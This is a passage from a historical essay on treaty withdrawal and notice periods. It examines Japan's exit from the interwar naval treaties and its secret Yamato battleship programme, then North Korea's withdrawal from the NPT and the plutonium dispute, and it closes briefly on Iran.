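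The years from 1933 to early 1935 are harder to classify as covert or open. The army more than doubled and the aircraft industry moved towards mass production before Germany admitted to rearming. Germany was still legally bound by the treaty and the work was officially secret, but the French general staff could count the divisions, so the secrecy mainly spared other governments from having to respond in public.

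## Japan, 1934 to 1941: two years' notice, used to design forbidden battleships

Japan, unlike Germany, left its arms treaties lawfully. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it on two years' notice, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. It waited until the treaty had expired to start building the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, battleships almost twice the treaty's maximum size. Its navy had drawn up most of the plans during the notice period.

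The other parties had two years' notice, eight times what the NPT later required. They used it poorly, partly because the treaties restrained them too and partly because they had only a vague idea of what Japan was planning.

### The limits and the two-year clause

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty. It mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. No capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre above 16 inches, according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The tonnage was standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or spare boiler water. Smaller warships, apart from aircraft carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches.

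Each country also had a total tonnage limit for capital ships and another for carriers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) added limits for other types of ship.

| Total tonnage | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
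| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The treaties provided for no inspectors, so each country reported its own ships. For a new capital ship, it had to give the dates of government authorization and keel laying, the standard displacement and the main dimensions.

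Article XXIII kept the Washington treaty in force until at least the end of 1936. Any party could end it by giving two years' written notice, without stating reasons. The treaty then ended for all five countries, which had to meet in conference within a year. The London treaty would expire at the end of 1936 in any case.

The London treaty also barred the three largest navies from laying the keel of any new capital ship between 1931 and 1936. Japan's notice period fell entirely within those years, so the United States and Britain could not begin building battleships in response until Japan was free to build its own. Until then all three could draw plans, develop guns and enlarge their shipyards.

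### Japan's objection to the ratio

Japan wanted to end the system of ratios. Its delegates had objected to the 5:5:3 ratio for capital ships at the Washington conference, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The ratio then divided the Japanese navy into a "treaty" faction and a "fleet" faction. *Lying to Ourselves* names Admiral Kato Kanji, a bitter opponent of the treaties, as the effective leader of the fleet faction, which was dominant by the mid-1930s.

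Japan proposed replacing the ratios with a common upper limit, the same maximum for all three large navies. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, said Japan would discard half its navy to get one, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*. In the note he delivered with the formal notice, printed as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan called for the abolition or strictest limitation of "aggressive war vessels" and denied any intention of "naval aggrandisement". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed.

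Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied in a *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that countries should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets because their defensive needs differed. The United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had a worldwide empire, so equal totals would probably have made Japan by far the strongest power in the western Pacific. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) added that the Washington treaty had already made Japan safe in its own waters by stopping the other powers from fortifying bases within striking distance.

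The ratio was unequal and caused real resentment. Admiral Nagano Osami called it a source of "permanent and profound discontent" among the Japanese people. But Japan's security argument was fairly weak. Its offer to disarm is also hard to reconcile with its navy's work at the time on ships of 49,000 tons or more, although a government can sincerely want an agreement and still prepare for the talks to fail.

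Nobody disputed Japan's right to leave. An American telegram from the end of 1934, published by the State Department, described giving notice as something Japan "has a legal right to do".

### Lawful plans and unlawful cruisers

The Washington treaty banned building or acquiring oversized battleships but did not ban designing them. In 1934 and 1935, according to Navypedia, the Japanese navy considered 24 designs of 49,000 to 68,000 tons. By October 1935 it had settled on nine 18.1-inch guns and a speed of 27 knots. It finished the design in March 1937, after replacing the planned mix of diesel engines and steam turbines with turbines alone.

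Accounts differ on when the work began. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016) dates the start of planning to autumn 1935, while *Yamato class genesis* (Warship Projects, 2018) traces the design to the very early 1930s. The Japanese destroyed much of the documentation at the end of the war (*Yamato*, Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2023), which may explain some of the disagreement. Whichever date is right, most of the detailed work fell within the notice period.

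The Japanese navy's reasoning depended on the Panama Canal. American battleships had to fit through its locks to move between the Atlantic and the Pacific, which limited their width and therefore their size. Japan could not match the United States in numbers, but it could build a few ships larger than anything the Americans were likely to build.

Japan did break the treaties with its cruisers. When it enlarged the *Nachi* and her sister ships in the late 1920s, its naval staff knew the ships would exceed the 10,000-ton limit. Weapons and Warfare puts the *Nachi* at about 11,250 tons. Italy also deliberately exceeded the limit with its Zara class.

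The *Mogami* class is a clearer case of covert preparation. By the early 1930s Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it announced four light cruisers of 8,500 tons, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The naval staff secretly required a design that would let crews quickly replace these with 8-inch guns if Japan left the treaties. Raeder used the same method with his patrol boats, which went to sea without their torpedo tubes. According to Pyke, the *Mogami* displaced 11,169 tons when completed. That figure probably includes some fuel, so it is not quite comparable to the treaty limit, but Pyke still counts the ship as a violation.

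Trying to fit a heavy cruiser into a light cruiser's tonnage produced a bad ship. On the *Mogami*'s trials in March 1935, welds failed, fuel tanks ruptured and the hull bent enough to jam two turrets. A new torpedo boat, the *Tomozuru*, had capsized in a storm a year earlier because she was top-heavy. In September 1935 a typhoon damaged many more ships and tore the bow off a destroyer. The navy had to strengthen much of its fleet and rebuilt the *Mogami* class at almost 13,000 tons. It fitted the 8-inch guns after the treaties expired, when the change was legal.

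The failures also helped to hide the violation. American officers thought the ships were barely seaworthy, so they saw little reason to doubt the official 8,500 tons. When the American naval attaché in Tokyo correctly reported the new guns in April 1940, the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it believed the ships could not carry them. By October 1942 the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) had raised the American estimate to 14,000 tons. The Americans had photographed the wreck of one of the four ships after the Battle of Midway that June.

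### From notice to finished ship

| Date | Japan | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | | Congress authorizes a navy up to the treaty limits |
| 1934–1935 | Studies 24 battleship designs | Hold talks with Japan in London until December 1934 |
| 29 December 1934 | Gives notice | |
| October 1935 | Settles the *Yamato*'s main features | |
| December 1935 – March 1936 | Leaves the London naval conference in January | Sign a new treaty with France |
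| 31 December 1936 | Treaties expire | Treaties expire |
| January 1937 | | Britain lays the keels of two battleships |
| March 1937 | Finishes the design and orders two ships | |
| October–November 1937 | Lays the *Yamato*'s keel | United States lays the keel of the *North Carolina* |
| February 1938 | Refuses to disclose its plans | Ask Japan to disclose its plans |
| March 1938 | Lays the *Musashi*'s keel | Start the process of raising their tonnage limit |
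| May 1938 | | Congress authorizes a 20 percent larger navy |
| July 1940 | | Congress authorizes a further 70 percent |
| December 1941 | *Yamato* enters service | |

The *Yamato* entered service almost seven years after Japan gave notice. Japan's remaining time was therefore about 84 months, compared with six months in the invented example, and the notice period covered less than a third of it.

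The two-year wait probably delayed Japan's battleships very little. Japan had no finished design when it gave notice, and it did not complete the one it eventually used until March 1937. The navy might have worked faster without the wait, but it took another eight months after finishing the design to lay the first keel, so the treaty does not seem to have held it up.

Because of the timing, Japan also did not have to disclose the two ships. The duty to disclose a new battleship began when the government authorized it, and Japan ordered the ships three months after that duty had lapsed.

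### Secrecy once Japan was free

After leaving the treaties, Japan hid the two battleships more thoroughly than it had hidden the plans for them. American officers relied heavily on Japan's published naval budgets, which were usually truthful, but the Japanese navy concealed part of the ships' cost by budgeting for destroyers it never meant to build. It also officially labelled their 18.1-inch guns as 40-centimetre (about 16-inch) guns.

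At Kure, where the *Yamato* was under construction, the navy fenced off the building site and covered the harbour-facing windows of passing trains. The yard at Nagasaki was more exposed, so the navy hung large curtains around it and built a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. Workers there took an oath of secrecy, and if one fell ill, the yard held his job open rather than bring in a replacement.

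Foreign officers could once learn a lot by visiting. At the Sasebo naval yard in February 1931, a Japanese officer told American visitors about problems with hull paint and the layout of torpedo tubes on submarines. The next American inspection came almost five years later, after Japan had given notice, and the attaché wrote that he had learned nothing of value. By 1937 he was meeting similar restrictions at every naval establishment. Japan had no treaty obligation to allow such visits.

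The best early estimates came while Japan was still bound by the treaties. Captain Fred Rogers, the American naval attaché, reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. He also passed on secret testimony in which Nagano, by then navy minister, told parliament that ships suited to Japan's needs would remove "the necessity for numerical equality". That December the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, reported in a telegram published as *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1936) that the naval attachés in Tokyo thought a 50,000-ton battleship possible, and that Britain had information about Japanese tests of an 18-inch gun.

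American estimates then got worse for several years. The table draws on Grew, Pyke and NavWeaps' history of American intelligence on the ships.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | American attaché, from reported designs | 45,000–55,000 | |
| December 1936 | Attachés in Tokyo | up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
| January 1938 | British, German and French attachés | 45,000 | twelve 16-inch |
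| October 1939 | American attaché | 40,000–43,000 | twelve 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | US photo interpreters and ship designers | at least 60,000 | nine 18-inch |
| December 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 45,000 | nine 16-inch |
| *Actual* | | *64,000* | *nine 18.1-inch* |

The 1944 estimate came from an aerial photograph that happened to show one of the ships in a corner. The designers worked out the size correctly but argued that such a ship would be impractical. That June a captured Japanese clerk repeated the navy's jokes about its "special type" 40-centimetre gun, which convinced the intelligence officer questioning him. By April 1945 the staff of the American force waiting for the *Yamato* off Okinawa were using the right calibre.

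Secrecy explains much of the error, but many Americans also expected Japan to build what their own navy was building. One popular writer called turrets with several 18-inch guns technologically impossible. But American officers believed false reports of 17,000-ton Japanese cruisers. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six large cruisers to counter them, and Japan then ordered six in response.

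### What the other powers did with the time

The notice period gave the other powers a fixed date to work towards, and Britain used it reasonably well. It had battleship designs ready and laid the keels of the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. The United States laid the keel of the *North Carolina* that October. In 1936 the Americans had intercepted radio messages from the speed trials of the rebuilt battleship *Nagato* and learned that the ship was faster than they had assumed, so their navy raised the speed it required of its new battleships.

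But all these ships kept to the old 35,000-ton limit. The United States, Britain and France had spent much of the notice period negotiating a successor treaty, which they signed in London in March 1936 after Japan had walked out. The treaty (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) kept the tonnage limit until the end of 1942 and lowered the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches. Members also had to send each other the details of every significant ship at least four months before laying its keel, but Japan, which had not signed, had no such obligation.

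The treaty had escalator clauses that let members exceed its limits if an outsider did. One allowed 16-inch guns again if Japan had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Early that year, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain prepared to tell Japan that Japan had to decide whether to be the only power opposing the lower limit. Japan refused the limit. The Americans were able to give the *North Carolina* 16-inch guns, but Britain had already started its ships and kept 14-inch guns to avoid delay.

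The tonnage clause was harder to use because it applied when a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired an oversized ship, and Japan was keeping its oversized ships secret. On 5 February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan for its plans, and Britain made clear that it would invoke the clause if Japan did not answer. A Japanese naval official said that giving the assurance they wanted would be a step back towards the "yoke of the ratio system", according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. Japan's refusal arrived a week later, Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1938).

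Even then the treaty required three months of consultation. In March 1938 Britain wanted a new limit of about 42,000 tons, according to a summary of diplomatic cables at The Black Vault, but the powers settled on 45,000, three and a half years after Japan's notice. The new limit was still 19,000 tons below the *Yamato*'s displacement.

The American and British governments spent much of the notice period hoping for another agreement. On the day Japan gave notice, Hull pointed out that there were two years in which to "consider the situation" and offered to negotiate. When the treaties were about to expire, the British ambassador in Tokyo still expected Japan to seek some kind of naval agreement. The hope was reasonable, since a new treaty would have been much cheaper than a new fleet, but it gave both governments a reason not to plan much larger ships of their own.

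Domestic politics had a similar effect. Congress had authorized a treaty-sized navy in 1934, but it paid for the ships year by year during the Depression and was more interested in keeping the country neutral. In 1939 the House of Representatives rejected money for harbour works on Guam, although the United States was by then free to strengthen its Pacific bases. That June, Hanson Baldwin, the naval correspondent of the *New York Times*, tried to get a Japanese denial that he could use against American plans for giant battleships. Britain was more worried about Germany, with which it had signed a naval agreement in 1935. The largest American expansion, in July 1940, followed the fall of France.

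Without breaking any treaty, the United States could have designed a 60,000-ton ship, developed a larger gun and prepared a dock before 1937. The *Yamato* took just over four years to build, so an American equivalent laid down in late 1937 might have been ready at about the same time. But Congress would have had to pay for a ship too wide for the Panama Canal on the basis of an attaché's report about designs.

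Such a ship would probably not have been worth building. The historian Malcolm Muir argues that ignorance of the *Yamato* led the Americans to rearm against "irrelevant benchmarks", such as expiring treaty limits and British ships they would never fight. Pyke partly agrees but thinks the mistake made little difference. The two Japanese battleships sat idle for most of the war, and American aircraft sank both. The United States designed the *Montana* class, which could have fought them on equal terms, but it kept diverting the steel to aircraft carriers and cancelled the ships in July 1943.

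## North Korea, 1985 to 2006: undeclared nuclear work and a one-day notice

North Korea was the first state to announce that it was leaving the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it claimed that only that one day of the period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Like Germany, North Korea did forbidden work in secret before it renounced the treaty, but that work contributed less to the speed of its exit. North Korea could move quickly in 2003 because it had about 8,000 used fuel rods, which inspectors had been watching for eight years.

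### Late safeguards and the plutonium discrepancy

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply the power reactors it wanted. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A new member has 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997). It blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea, and signed in January 1992, after the United States announced their withdrawal.

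North Korea started up a small 5-megawatt (electric) reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, in 1986 and began work on a reprocessing plant around 1987. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium that has formed in it, which can be used in a bomb.

The safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. In its first declaration, on 4 May, North Korea listed the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. It also declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

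Inspectors sampled this plutonium and the radioactive waste from reprocessing. Both carry traces of the fuel they came from, so plutonium and waste from one operation should match, but these did not. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the head of the agency, told the Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match". The mismatch pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that it had not shown. The samples also suggested several reprocessing operations instead of one, but inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

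A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that producing each kilogram left about 200 cubic metres of waste. The agency therefore concentrated on two sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Its officials had visited one in September 1992, a military building that their hosts said had one storey. Satellite photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. That autumn someone covered the other site with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees.

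Blix first asked for an informal visit. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection, the first the agency had demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying both sites were military. The agency's 35-state Board of Governors backed Blix on 25 February, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March.

North Korea did offer an explanation for the discrepancy, in a memorandum from its atomic energy department that Pak (1995) passed on in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. The memorandum blamed the plutonium figures on an averaging error by the agency. It traced the odd waste to a laboratory experiment in 1975, when scientists had poured leftover solution into the waste tank. During his visit in 1992, Blix had heard about experiments in those years, so the second explanation was not a complete invention. Samples from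 the two sites could have largely settled the matter, but North Korea would not allow them.

By 1993, the agency had good evidence of undeclared plutonium but did not know how much there was. American intelligence later estimated that North Korea had enough for one or two weapons. According to Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, a State Department official said in January 2003 that the intelligence agencies believed North Korea had already built the weapons, while the CIA would publicly say only that North Korea had the plutonium. South Korea's prime minister told parliament the following month that nobody had confirmed that any weapon existed.

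### The Agreed Framework

In April 1993 the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty. The United States opened talks with North Korea instead, and in a joint statement on 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

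For the next year North Korea let inspectors service their cameras and seals but do little else. In May 1994 it began to unload the reactor's fuel. The agency wanted the rods removed in a way that would let it reconstruct the core's history. If they were the original rods, as North Korea claimed, most of the plutonium should still be inside them. If North Korea had replaced the core earlier, the first load might have supplied the missing plutonium. North Korea removed the rods so quickly and with so little order that the agency lost almost all chance of finding out. In a 1995 memorandum, North Korea maintained that it had kept later measurement possible and pointed out that two inspectors had been present.

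On 13 June North Korea left the IAEA, but this did not end its safeguards agreement. Three days later the United States proposed sanctions, which North Korea had said would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and the talks that followed led to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994.

| North Korea would | The United States would |
|---|---|
| Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and later dismantle them | Arrange two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003 |
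| Store the used fuel and dispose of it without reprocessing it at home | Arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished |
| Remain a party to the NPT | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons |
| Comply fully with safeguards before key nuclear parts arrived | Ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations, as North Korea would too |

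Observers at the time expected the agency to wait at least five to seven years before it could inspect the two suspected waste sites. Fischer believed the United States had decided that it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not accept North Korea separating more.

The freeze prevented North Korea from producing a good deal of plutonium. The small reactor alone could have made about 6 kilograms a year, or nearly 50 kilograms over the next eight years. Fischer estimates that the unfinished 50-megawatt reactor could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms a year if completed.

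But the old fuel stayed at Yongbyon. Alvarez (2020), who went there in November 1994 with the first official American delegation, describes about 48 tons of it in a pool, holding enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons. The IAEA sealed the fuel, monitored it with cameras and kept inspectors at the site continuously.

### The disputed enrichment programme

Uranium enrichment is another route to a bomb, and it does not require a reactor. It raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges.

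In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly visited Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. On 16 October the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted it. North Korea called this a fabrication and said it had only claimed to be entitled to nuclear weapons if the United States broke their agreements. The IAEA twice asked for clarification and got no direct answer. In January 2004 a North Korean vice minister, Kim Gye Gwan, again denied that the country had an enrichment programme and told American visitors, "We chose the plutonium path", according to slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022).

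In 2002 the public case that North Korea had a uranium enrichment program rested on American intelligence and an American account of a private meeting. Later evidence strengthened it. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, describe the IAEA's conclusion that uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, found in a cylinder shipped to Libya in 2001 "very likely" came from North Korea. If so, North Korea could make the gas before 2001, at an undeclared plant and while the freeze was in force. In November 2010 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon. The centrifuges appeared to follow a design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied to Libya and Iran.

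This supports the charge of undeclared uranium work but does not show how far the work had got by 2002. Making the gas is only a step before enriching it, and North Korea could have built the entire 2010 plant after leaving the treaty. In March 2003 a panel of former American officials, including Clinton's secretary of state and defence secretary, judged that enrichment would not yield significant quantities of bomb material for years and that the plutonium was much more urgent.

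### North Korea's case that Washington broke its commitments first

On 14 November 2002 the American-led consortium in charge of the reactors and the oil suspended oil shipments because of the alleged enrichment. North Korea said this ended the last American commitment still in operation, and set out its full case in a report by its news agency, KCNA (2003).

KCNA complained mainly about the reactors. The Agreed Framework set a deadline of April 1995 for the supply contract, but the parties did not sign it until that December. Workers did not break ground until August 1997, and by the target year of 2003 they had barely got beyond the foundations. KCNA also complained that the oil had come irregularly instead of in equal monthly amounts, and that the United States had waited until 1999 to lift most of the sanctions it eased.

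North Korea also said the United States was planning pre-emptive nuclear strikes. President George W. Bush had placed North Korea in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and a leaked version of an American policy review listed it among the countries against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons. Kerr confirms the listing but finds no mention of pre-emptive nuclear strikes in the leaked text.

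North Korea was largely right about the reactor delays. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) acknowledges them, though it adds that construction had kept to schedule since February 2000 and that the first key nuclear parts were due in mid-2005. The Agreed Framework required full compliance before those parts arrived, and the agency estimated that it needed three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, so it had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002. North Korea would not even discuss a programme of work, because it believed that it owed full inspections only after the turbines and other non-nuclear parts had been delivered. The Agreed Framework's wording gave each side some support, so each could accuse the other of delay.

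American delays might have justified ending the freeze, which was a bargain with the United States. They are a poor justification for leaving the NPT or refusing safeguards, which North Korea owed to all the treaty's parties. They also do not explain the undeclared plutonium, which North Korea must have separated before the United States promised it any reactors.

### From sealed fuel to weapons material

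On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, took note of the decision to restart the facilities and asked for a meeting to work out which seals and cameras ordinary safeguards would require. Although he did not insist that the facilities stay shut, North Korea went ahead without a meeting.

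| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2002 | North Korea cuts most seals at the reactor |
| 22 December | Cuts all seals and disables the cameras at the pond holding the fuel rods |
| 23–24 December | Does the same at the reprocessing plant |
| 27 December | Orders the inspectors to leave |
| 31 December | The last two inspectors leave |
| 10 January 2003 | Announces its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day |
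| Mid-January | Begins reprocessing the rods, by its own later account |
| 26 February | An American official reports that the reactor has restarted |
| End of June | Finishes reprocessing, by its own account |
| 8 January 2004 | Shows American visitors the empty pond |
| 10 February 2005 | Declares that it has nuclear weapons |
| 9 October 2006 | Tests a nuclear weapon |

The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, as much as the reactor could make in four or five years. Because it had them, North Korea could go straight to reprocessing in a plant it had already built, rather than first having to load fresh fuel, run the reactor for years and let the fuel cool. The CIA estimated that North Korea could make five or six more weapons by mid-2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

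North Korea had declared all of this material. The agency knew where the rods were, roughly how many there were, and on which day North Korea cut the seals. Monitoring gave other governments prompt and accurate warning, but the seals could not stop North Korea from removing the rods. The Agreed Framework had left several weapons' worth of plutonium on North Korean territory, and only North Korea's own restraint and its fear of a foreign response kept it from using the material.

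North Korea insisted that it was restarting its facilities to generate electricity. It said the reprocessing plant would make spent fuel from its future power stations safe to store. This explanation was hard to believe, since the power stations did not yet exist and the fuel from the small reactor was already in storage.

When Hecker visited in January 2004, his hosts handed him what they said was plutonium metal from the rods. He could not confirm this on the spot. According to the Arms Control Association, he later told the Senate that even if the metal was plutonium, it might have come from an earlier batch. He and his colleagues still concluded that the rods were gone and that North Korea had most likely extracted the plutonium.

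### The argument over the last day

North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993. Under Article X, the withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June, but North Korea suspended the notice the day before. In January 2003 it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of that withdrawal in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. On this view, the notice period that had passed before the suspension still counted, and the one remaining day would end on 11 January.

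North Korea had long been preparing this argument. From June 1993 it claimed a "unique status", neither fully in the treaty nor out of it, in which it owed the agency only enough access to keep the cameras running. KCNA quotes an American official and Blix as acknowledging this status. But Blix seems to have been describing what North Korea would allow, since he had already reported in December 1993 that such limited access could no longer give any meaningful assurance.

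ElBaradei called the unique status "legally untenable", and the agency's governing bodies had always treated the safeguards agreement as fully in force. North Korea had also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party to the NPT. A state remains a party during its notice period, so the promise does not strictly contradict North Korea's claim, but the United States would have had little reason to value a promise that North Korea could end on one day's notice.

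General treaty law also gives little support to North Korea's one-day notice. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one. If the 1993 suspension was in fact a revocation, North Korea had to restart the notice period.

North Korea also had to state the extraordinary events behind its decision to withdraw. In 1993 these were the demand for a special inspection and an American military exercise with South Korea. In 2003 they included the "axis of evil" speech and alleged plans for a pre-emptive attack, which the 1993 notice could not have covered. If a state could keep a nearly completed notice in reserve, it could remain one day from withdrawal indefinitely, and the other parties would never again have three months to respond.

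Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, finds that North Korea failed to give the required notice, but notes that Article X words the requirement as a promise and not as a condition of a valid exit. The withdrawal might therefore have taken effect at once, leaving other states to claim compensation for any harm caused by the missing notice. It might instead have taken effect after three months, whatever North Korea intended, though Kirgis thinks even that is uncertain.

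| View of the notice | Date North Korea left the NPT |
|---|---|
| The notice of 1993 resumed with one day left | 11 January 2003 |
| The announcement of January 2003 started a new three months | 10 April 2003 |
| North Korea never gave proper notice | It is still a party |

*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) describes the second view as the most widely held. Japan took the third view. Its chief cabinet secretary said in April 2003 that Japan had received no official notification and still considered North Korea bound by the treaty, according to VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003).

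The treaty's parties never settled North Korea's status. Russia, Britain and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records, could not agree on it, and the Security Council offered no guidance. When the parties met in Geneva on 28 April, the Hungarian chairman, László Molnár, found them divided. He told Kucia in *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* that he feared a "procedural quagmire". He therefore kept North Korea's nameplate himself and did not open a debate. The next year's chairman did the same.

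Not ruling on whether North Korea had left the treaty let the meetings get on with other business. Ruling that it had left would have meant accepting a withdrawal made in breach of safeguards, while ruling that it had not would have kept a state openly working towards nuclear weapons on the list of members. The dispute continued, and in May 2026, during another conference of the parties, North Korea's UN representative was still rejecting Western demands that it "fulfill the treaty obligations", according to Newswav's *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

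### What a full three months would have changed

If North Korea had accepted a full notice period and kept the rods under seal until 10 April, it would have started reprocessing about twelve weeks later than it says it did. At the same pace, it would have finished in late September 2003 instead of at the end of June. It would also have been open to inspection for three more months, and other governments could have negotiated while the plutonium was still in the pond.

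If North Korea had given proper notice but kept working, its physical progress would have been the same. By its own later account, it was about halfway through reprocessing its spent fuel rods on 10 April 2003, when the notice period would have ended. Its officials claimed that month to have finished, but few people believed them. Inspectors would still have had a legal right to be there, but North Korea had expelled them ten days before it announced its withdrawal.

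Other governments' actions that winter suggest that they would not have made much use of a full notice period. Most believed that North Korea was bound by the treaty until 10 April, so in their view they had the three months anyway.

On the day of the announcement, ElBaradei gave North Korea "a matter of weeks" to cooperate before the case went to the Security Council. The IAEA's Board voted on 12 February to refer the case to the Council, 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. A week later the Council referred it to experts. One diplomat told Reuters that members would say they had "received the ball" and were studying it, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). The Council next met on 9 April, the day before the notice would have run out. China and Russia had already blocked an American-led attempt to issue a critical statement, and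 the meeting ended with members expressing concern.

China argued that Council action would complicate diplomacy, and North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Russia wanted direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang. The United States was about to invade Iraq and did not press the Council to act. It sent long-range bombers to Guam, where they arrived on 6 March, but it refused to negotiate one-on-one with North Korea or to reward it for keeping existing promises. It did not treat the withdrawal itself as very important, and White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said that leaving a treaty was "secondary" to having violated it.

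The panel of former officials saw the danger more clearly, warning on 5 March that North Korea was apparently moving the rods out of reach of inspectors and air strikes. It urged the government to open direct talks and to threaten force if reprocessing went ahead. By North Korea's account, reprocessing had already been under way for about seven weeks. The best time to respond was probably before the rods left the pond. That period began when North Korea cut the seals on 22 December and may have been ending by the time it announced its exit.

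*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the treaty system worked in this case because it exposed North Korea's violations, which was all its designers had equipped it to do. This fairly describes 1992, when a few laboratory samples revealed the discrepancy and eventually led to the freeze. In the winter of 2002 to 2003, however, other governments knew about every important step within days or weeks but could not agree on what to do.

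### The interval from exit to test

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, almost exactly 45 months after it announced its withdrawal and 42 months after 10 April 2003, when the three months' notice it refused to give would have ended. That notice would have covered only a fifteenth of the time between the announcement and the test.

By that measure, North Korea's remaining time was much longer than the six months in the invented example and about half as long as Japan's seven years with the *Yamato*. But the measure probably overstates the time other states had, because a state may build a working device long before testing it, and North Korea had claimed to have weapons 20 months before its test. The interval to the end of reprocessing was less than six months. If American intelligence was right about the older plutonium, North Korea may have had one or two weapons before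 it left the treaty.

Kim Gye Gwan thought the delay had worked in his country's favour. Hecker told the Senate in *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* that Kim had warned his American visitors in January 2004 that with more time "our nuclear arsenal could grow in quality and quantity". The Security Council, which had failed to agree on a statement in April 2003, imposed sanctions five days after the 2006 nuclear test.

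## Iran and the unreformed exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

No state has left the NPT since North Korea announced its exit in 2003, but Iran's parliament now has bills ready to withdraw from the treaty. Iran would have to give three months' notice and state its reasons, under the same rules that North Korea stretched. Governments spent years discussing how to tighten those rules, but they adopted only some of the milder proposals and never amended the treaty.

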